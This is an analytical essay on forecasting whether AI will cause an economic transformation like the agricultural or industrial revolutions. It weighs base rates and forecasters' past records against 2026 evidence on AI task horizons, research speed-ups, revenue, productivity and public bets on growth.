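Good information doesn't always prevent this error. Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, said the iPhone had no chance of winning a significant share of the market. Luu points out that Ballmer's information was as good as his predecessors' when they foresaw the importance of the internet.

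A few famous mistakes can't show whether missed changes are as common as false alarms. Wise's study compared the two kinds of prediction and found that predictions of no change were not significantly more accurate than predictions of change. That result covers technology in general, but for changes as large as the arrival of farming or industry, a forecast of "not in the next 20 years" would have been right in almost every year of history.

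### How much a poor record should count

No change on the scale of farming or industry has happened since 1900, so every announcement since then that one was imminent has been wrong. These failures add little information beyond the low base rate. A forecaster who has already started from that base rate should not lower the estimate again because of them.

Suppose an epochal technological change begins in 10 of every 200 decades, and prominent people predict that one is imminent in 9 of those 10 decades and in 114 of the other 190. Their predictions are then wrong in 114 of 123 decades, or about 93 percent of the time. Yet the chance of a change is 7.3 percent in a decade with a prediction, compared with 5 percent overall.

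An announcement in this example has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, because people announce a change in 90 percent of the decades that have one and 60 percent of those that don't. It would be evidence against a change only if people made fewer announcements when a change was coming. A poor record is therefore a good reason not to trust a forecaster's confidence, but it can't refute the evidence behind a forecast.

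What people remember also distorts the record. Luu notes that a futurist who makes 500 predictions can build a reputation on 20 successes, since hardly anyone checks the rest. Critics repeat the most ridiculous failures, and cautious forecasts get less attention than the successes or the failures. When Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the 1970s, most thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. They were right, but Armstrong and Sotala appear to count the whole survey as one prediction in their data.

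Forecasts based on measured trends should also be judged differently from hopes, because anyone can check whether the trend is continuing. Armstrong and Sotala argue that people are fairly good at predicting the results of steady work, such as the regular improvement of computer chips, but bad at predicting when a new insight will come. People who expect human-level AI once computers reach a certain speed must therefore show that no new insight is needed.

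Even a forecast based on a trend can fail if the forecaster measures the trend badly or assumes too much about its future. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually and would be rising by more than a year annually within ten years. Luu found that the actual annual increase was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Von Foerster's population curve fitted the past much better but still failed once birth rates fell.

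Even when a trend continues, it supports forecasts only of what it measures. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling for decades after 1964, but the mass unemployment that the Triple Revolution committee expected computers to cause did not happen.

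## What the evidence about AI adds by late 2026

Depending on how time is measured, the historical record implies a 0.03 to 23 percent chance of a change on the scale of farming or industry within 50 years. To reach a 50 percent chance, a forecaster who starts at 0.03 percent needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 3,000, while one who starts at the 17 percent given by Gott's rule needs a ratio of only 5.

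A ratio of 3,000 is very hard to justify. Even if AI as good as today's were certain to appear in any world heading for an epochal change, it could appear in at most one in 3,000 of the other worlds. Nobody can be that sure, since electricity and computers also astonished people and neither clearly put the world economy into a new growth mode. On the same assumption, a ratio of 5 would allow AI this good to appear in one in five of the worlds with no such change ahead.

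Suppose that AI like today's would exist by now in 60 percent of the worlds heading for an epochal change and in 10 percent of the others. These guesses give a likelihood ratio of 6, which raises a prior probability of 17 percent to 55 percent and a prior of 23 percent to 64 percent, but raises 0.8 percent only to about 5 percent and 0.03 percent to 0.2 percent.

Longer tasks, new proofs, faster research and rising revenue all come largely from the same improvement in the same models, so we can't multiply their ratios as if they were independent evidence. Once we know that the models have improved, each of these developments is much less surprising. If each had a ratio of 3, multiplying would give 81, but the combined ratio may be far nearer to 3.

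### Longer tasks and mathematical proofs

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. In November 2026 METR reported that time horizons on its tasks, most of them in software, were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. At that pace, models would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in the autumn of 2028.

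The most striking results of 2026 came in mathematics. Live Science reported in September that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had taken 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. According to Quanta Magazine, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs the same month of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s.

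These proofs count heavily against the sceptical argument in deBoer's *The Rage of the AI Guy* that language models do not reason and that most of what they do well amounts to "tricks". Whether or not we call the process reasoning, it solved problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

The proofs are less informative about the economy, because mathematics is unusually easy to check. A computer program can verify every step of a formal proof, so an AI system can try thousands of approaches and discard the failures without human help. Few jobs have a comparable way to check results. Epoch AI, a research group, found that several measures of AI capability began rising faster around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024, but it warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose results are harder to verify.

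Evidence from inside AI companies supports the warning. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. The real research tasks that AI completes at these companies are much shorter than METR's horizons suggest. The length of task that OpenAI's systems could handle with an 80 percent success rate also grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implied.

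METR got a similar result when it tested six models on an open-ended research problem, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that human contributors spent roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent gain in speed. Each model could spend up to $10,000 per run, enough for a gain of about 4 percent at the human rate. The best two models gained about 1 and 1.5 percent, and two older models made no gains that held up when checked. The newer models did better than the older ones in this test, and better models have appeared since. Still, the gains were smaller than extrapolating from the time horizons alone would have suggested.

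### Faster research at Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up its own improvement at Anthropic. Models of explosive growth depend on this feedback loop. Anthropic gave METR information about its training runs and computing power, shared results from unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it considered that share very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

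METR gave little weight to an informal poll in which Anthropic's staff said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. A person who writes code 12 times faster may still wait as long for an experiment to finish. METR also warned that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, and that its index covers tasks that are easy to check. Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

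This is probably the most informative evidence of 2026 for a forecaster, because it bears directly on the mechanism behind the theories of explosive growth. It also surprised people who follow the subject closely. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help.)

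But an accelerating loop requires more than one doubling of speed. The faster progress would have to produce models that speed up research again, repeatedly. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades without causing an economic explosion. If AI takes over the easier half of a researcher's work, the pace of progress may double once and then stay there. Zvi says that, on a naive extrapolation, full self-improvement is less than a year away. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion and had changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times.

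### Revenue and adoption

Revenue is a rough measure of AI adoption. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. From the start of 2026 until Todd wrote, it grew at an eightfold annual rate.

This apparent acceleration does not require any company's growth rate to rise. Suppose one company has revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another has revenue of 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue goes from 11 to 45, then to about 223 and 1,429. The total grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company makes up more of it each year. Hanson's sum of growth modes accelerates for the same reason. Todd's figures are similar to those in the example, with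 OpenAI growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold.

Growth this fast can't last long, because the companies would soon need more revenue than their customers have. But it shows that businesses find AI worth paying for much sooner than they did electric motors. It doesn't show whether AI makes those businesses much more productive.

### Productivity, growth and jobs

American productivity has improved. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026) reports that output per hour in business grew by 2.5 percent a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, compared with 1.5 percent from 2005 to 2022 and 3.3 percent during the computer boom of 1996 to 2004. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives the most recent figure, growth of 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026.

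The U.S. economy has grown by about 2.5 percent a year for three years, according to *U.S. Productivity is Rising, but AI Doesn't Seem the Reason* (2026), even though employment growth slowed to almost zero. There is no sign of mass unemployment. HRD America reported a jobless rate of 4.0 percent for November 2026, and layoffs in September were little changed.

AI can't have caused much of the early improvement, because the faster period began only a few months after ChatGPT's release. Total factor productivity also hasn't followed labour productivity upwards. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* concludes that workers have so far become more productive because companies invested in better tools for them, without the broader efficiency gains that usually mark a productivity boom. Some of that investment is in AI, so AI may be raising output per hour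 mainly through spending on equipment.

In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, Frey (2026) puts more weight on the weak figures, citing a San Francisco Fed measure that grew by only 0.2 percent over the year to the end of 2025. He calls it labour productivity, but it is probably the bank's adjusted total factor productivity. The Overshoot, an economics newsletter, explains that the adjustment removes the effects of the business cycle. The adjusted measure is a better test of technology than output per hour, but a single year of data is weak evidence.

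The figures also change after publication. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) first put labour productivity growth in the last quarter of 2025 at an annual rate of 2.8 percent, but by May Frey was citing 1.8 percent. The bureau later raised its estimate for the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4 to 2.1 percent. These revisions are about as large as the whole improvement since 2023.

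### Frey's verification tax

Frey expects AI to fall short of even the brief computer boom because people with the relevant expertise must check its work, which Frey calls a "verification tax". A spreadsheet does arithmetic correctly and a search engine finds documents that exist, but AI writes the legal argument or computer program itself, and its mistakes can look correct.

How much AI raises productivity depends heavily on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a report takes eight hours to write and two to check. If AI writes it instantly, the job shrinks from ten hours to two, and the worker can produce five times as many reports. But if the AI's mistakes are so hard to spot that checking takes eight hours, the worker produces only 25 percent more than before. Checking is then a weak link of the kind Jones and Tonetti describe.

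Frey's evidence on this point is mixed, and some of it is old. An AI assistant made customer-support workers about 14 percent more productive, with most of the gain going to novices. Experienced programmers in a METR trial took about 19 percent longer with AI tools than without. But that trial used tools from early 2025, when the time horizon was around an hour, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

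Frey's general argument holds up better than the trial. AI has improved fastest on tasks that a machine can check, as we would expect if checking is the main constraint. That constraint will loosen if AI learns to check its own work reliably in law or medicine, and Frey gives no strong reason to think it never will. His argument about institutions is stronger, because courts, insurers and regulators need time to decide whose checks they will accept, however good the models become.

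### Why weak productivity figures fit both views

Electricity took 37 years to go from a useful version to a productivity boom, and computing took 24. ChatGPT is four years old, so someone who thinks AI will be another general-purpose technology should expect little effect on productivity yet, but so should most people who expect a new growth mode.

In the imaginary example below, AI adds 0.05 percentage points to annual growth in 2026, and its contribution doubles every year. The doubling continues in one future and stops in 2030 in the other.

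| Year | AI's contribution if doubling continues | AI's contribution if doubling stops in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2028 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2030 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2031 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 2033 | 6.4 | 0.8 |

The two futures are identical until 2030, so productivity figures up to then have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. In practice it would take even longer to tell them apart, because revisions of up to a percentage point would hide much of the difference in 2031. Fortune (2026) quotes San Francisco Fed researchers who similarly say that a long period of high growth is usually obvious only in hindsight.

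But the delay can explain weak figures only for a limited time. People who expect AI to transform the economy within five years should lower their estimates if adjusted productivity is still flat in 2030. Those who expect the main effects in the late 2030s would have less reason to lower theirs, but they should say in advance by what date weak figures would change their minds.

### How fast AI will spread

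In July 2026 more than 200 economists, AI researchers and technology leaders, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a short statement on AI and the economy. According to IBTimes UK's *AI May Give Us Only a Few Years*, they said AI could become "radically more powerful" within ten years and transform the economy more than the industrial revolution did, in far less time. Anton Korinek, one of the organisers, said that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers but may have only a few years to adapt to AI. Korinek was at Anthropic, on leave from his university.

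The statement is good evidence that many economists now take the possibility of such a transformation seriously, but it doesn't show how likely they think it is, because it contains no probabilities. An economist who gives the transformation a 10 percent chance could sign as honestly as one who gives it 90 percent.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known opposing view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they allow that AI could change a great deal. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the slower stage in which people adopt those products and organisations change how they work. They expect this last stage to take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

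In November 2026 Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But they still expect the speed of the transformation to depend on how quickly people and organisations change, and they see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. This position is stronger than doubting what AI can do, because the proofs of 2026 do not weaken it.

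Hanson agrees that general-purpose technologies spread slowly, and adds that earlier waves of excitement about automation also promised cheap substitutes for human brains. He thinks people who notice how fast their own AI tools are improving should instead watch how fast firms use them to change large parts of the economy. A slow decade for AI is consistent with his growth-mode forecasts, which imply an economy that doubles in weeks but allowed about a century for the change.

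The strongest reply is that AI could speed up its own adoption. A company that adopted computers had to hire technicians, buy specialist software and retrain its staff. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander argues that sufficiently capable AI could do all of that work. He estimates a 25 percent chance that AI will do half of all knowledge work within three years of becoming able to do 90 percent of knowledge jobs, and a 50 percent chance within ten years. Personal computers took about 20 years to spread after they became invaluable for most jobs. Alexander accepts that regulation could make the delay much longer. AI can't remove legal barriers such as medical licensing by itself.

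### Forecasts and a bet on growth

Much of the disagreement among forecasters is about this delay. In one set of forecasts of American economic growth in 2030, disagreement over how capable AI would become explained 0.3 percent of the variation, while disagreement over what a given level of capability would do to the economy explained 16.1 percent. Further breakthroughs in AI may therefore do little to reduce disagreement among these forecasters.

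Alexander gives a 25 percent chance that AI will be able to do 90 percent of knowledge jobs by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. In the scenario he considers most likely, AI reaches that point in 2031 and economic growth takes off in the late 2030s or early 2040s. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 35 percent chance that AI would matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040, though they were ranking AI's importance rather than predicting economic growth.

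The philosopher William MacAskill and the economist Benjamin Moll have bet on a more precise question. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms, which they and three others agreed in August. MacAskill's side wins if American output per person, after inflation, rises at least 15 percent above its previous peak within a year at any time up to the end of 2033. The five staked $300,000 in total, at odds that imply a 20 percent chance of such growth.

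Because output is compared with its previous peak, a 15 percent rise after a 12 percent fall in a recession wouldn't count. Output would be only about 1 percent above the old peak. People accept a bet when they think the odds favour them, so MacAskill's side presumably thinks the chance is higher than 20 percent and Moll's side thinks it is lower.

### deBoer's wager

deBoer's wager, offered to Alexander in February 2026, was meant to replace arguments about vague terms such as AGI with official statistics. For deBoer to win, all 17 of his conditions must hold on 14 February 2029. Unemployment, for example, must be no higher than 18 percent. Traders on Manifold, a prediction site that uses play money, have estimated the chance that each condition will hold.

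| Condition | Chance that it holds |
|---|---|
| US output is between 30 percent below and 35 percent above its level in February 2026 | 86% |
| Software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers together lose no more than 45 percent of their jobs | 85% |
| The top 1 percent receive less than 35 percent of income | 85% |
| Productivity grows by no more than 8 percent in any year, or 20 percent over three years | 78% |
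| No official occupational category loses half its jobs | 71% |

If these five conditions were independent, the Manifold figures would imply a 34 percent chance that all five hold. Yet traders in Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* put the chance that all 17 hold at 61 percent. They seem to think the conditions will mostly hold or fail together, as they would if the main danger to deBoer were one enormous disruption. Kling also gives deBoer about a 60 percent chance of winning, but expects many or all of the conditions to fail within six to eight years.

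Alexander turned down the three-year version. *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* (2026) quotes him as replying that he expected AGI in the early 2030s and large economic effects some years later, and that he would accept the same bet for 2036. According to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), deBoer saw this as a retreat from an extravagant claim to a safer one.

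That is unfair to Alexander, whose estimates imply that he would probably lose a three-year bet. Multiplying his 25 percent chance of sufficiently capable AI by 2027 by his 25 percent chance of a delay under three years gives about a 6 percent chance of both. deBoer has a better case against people who predict that AI will replace most office workers within a year or two. Mustafa Suleyman said in February 2026 that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months, so a wager ending in 2029 would test his prediction with time to spare.

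The wager is a flawed test of epochal change. deBoer could win even if productivity grew by 6 percent a year, nearly twice as fast as in the computer boom. He could also lose because one small occupation, such as translation, lost half its jobs while the rest of the economy carried on as usual. Forum user zeshen would take deBoer's side on every condition except the one about occupations. deBoer says he set the limits so wide because shocks unrelated to AI can also disrupt the economy, as when unemployment reached about 15 percent during the pandemic.

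### Telling a growth mode from a general-purpose technology

A better test would use outcomes that are likely under one view and unlikely under the other. The thresholds below are judgements based on the largest productivity booms so far.

| Measure | If AI is another general-purpose technology | If AI starts a new growth mode |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour in rich countries | Grows by 3 or 4 percent a year for a decade or so, then slows | Grows by more than 6 percent a year and keeps accelerating for some time |
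| Adjusted total factor productivity | Rises for a time as industries reorganise | Rises in most industries at once, faster than in any earlier boom |
| Speed of AI research | Doubles once or twice, then levels off | Keeps doubling, with each doubling sooner than the last |
| Kinds of work that AI does well | Mostly tasks that are cheap to check | Open-ended and physical work as well |

Growth has to last before it counts as a new mode. The American economy grew by 18.9 percent in 1942 because of the war, so a single year above 15 percent would win MacAskill his bet without showing that a new mode had begun. The growth also has to occur in the world economy or its richest countries, since poorer countries can grow quickly by catching up. China grew by nearly 10 percent a year for three decades, largely by adopting technology that already existed elsewhere.

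Losing the bet wouldn't rule out a new growth mode either. In the scenario where AI's contribution keeps doubling, it would add 6.4 percentage points to growth in 2033. Total growth would still be well below 15 percent that year, but two years later AI alone would add more than 25 points.

Some popular indicators are poor tests of whether AI is an epochal change. Workers' share of American output fell to 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The share would probably fall much further if AI replaced most workers, but a general-purpose technology can also lower it. And if a few essential tasks still need people, wages for those tasks could rise enough to keep the share high even during very fast growth. Unemployment is also a poor test, because it depends on recessions and on how quickly people find other work.

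The pace of AI research should give the earliest useful signal, because research can speed up years before most of the economy has reorganised. The most informative result would come from a repeat of METR's assessment in 2027 that covered open-ended research and published more of its evidence. If the pace of progress had doubled again, mainly because of AI, it would be much harder to believe that the speed-up was a one-off gain. If the pace had stayed at about twice the old rate, the case that AI is another general-purpose technology would be stronger, even if AI had solved several more famous problems.
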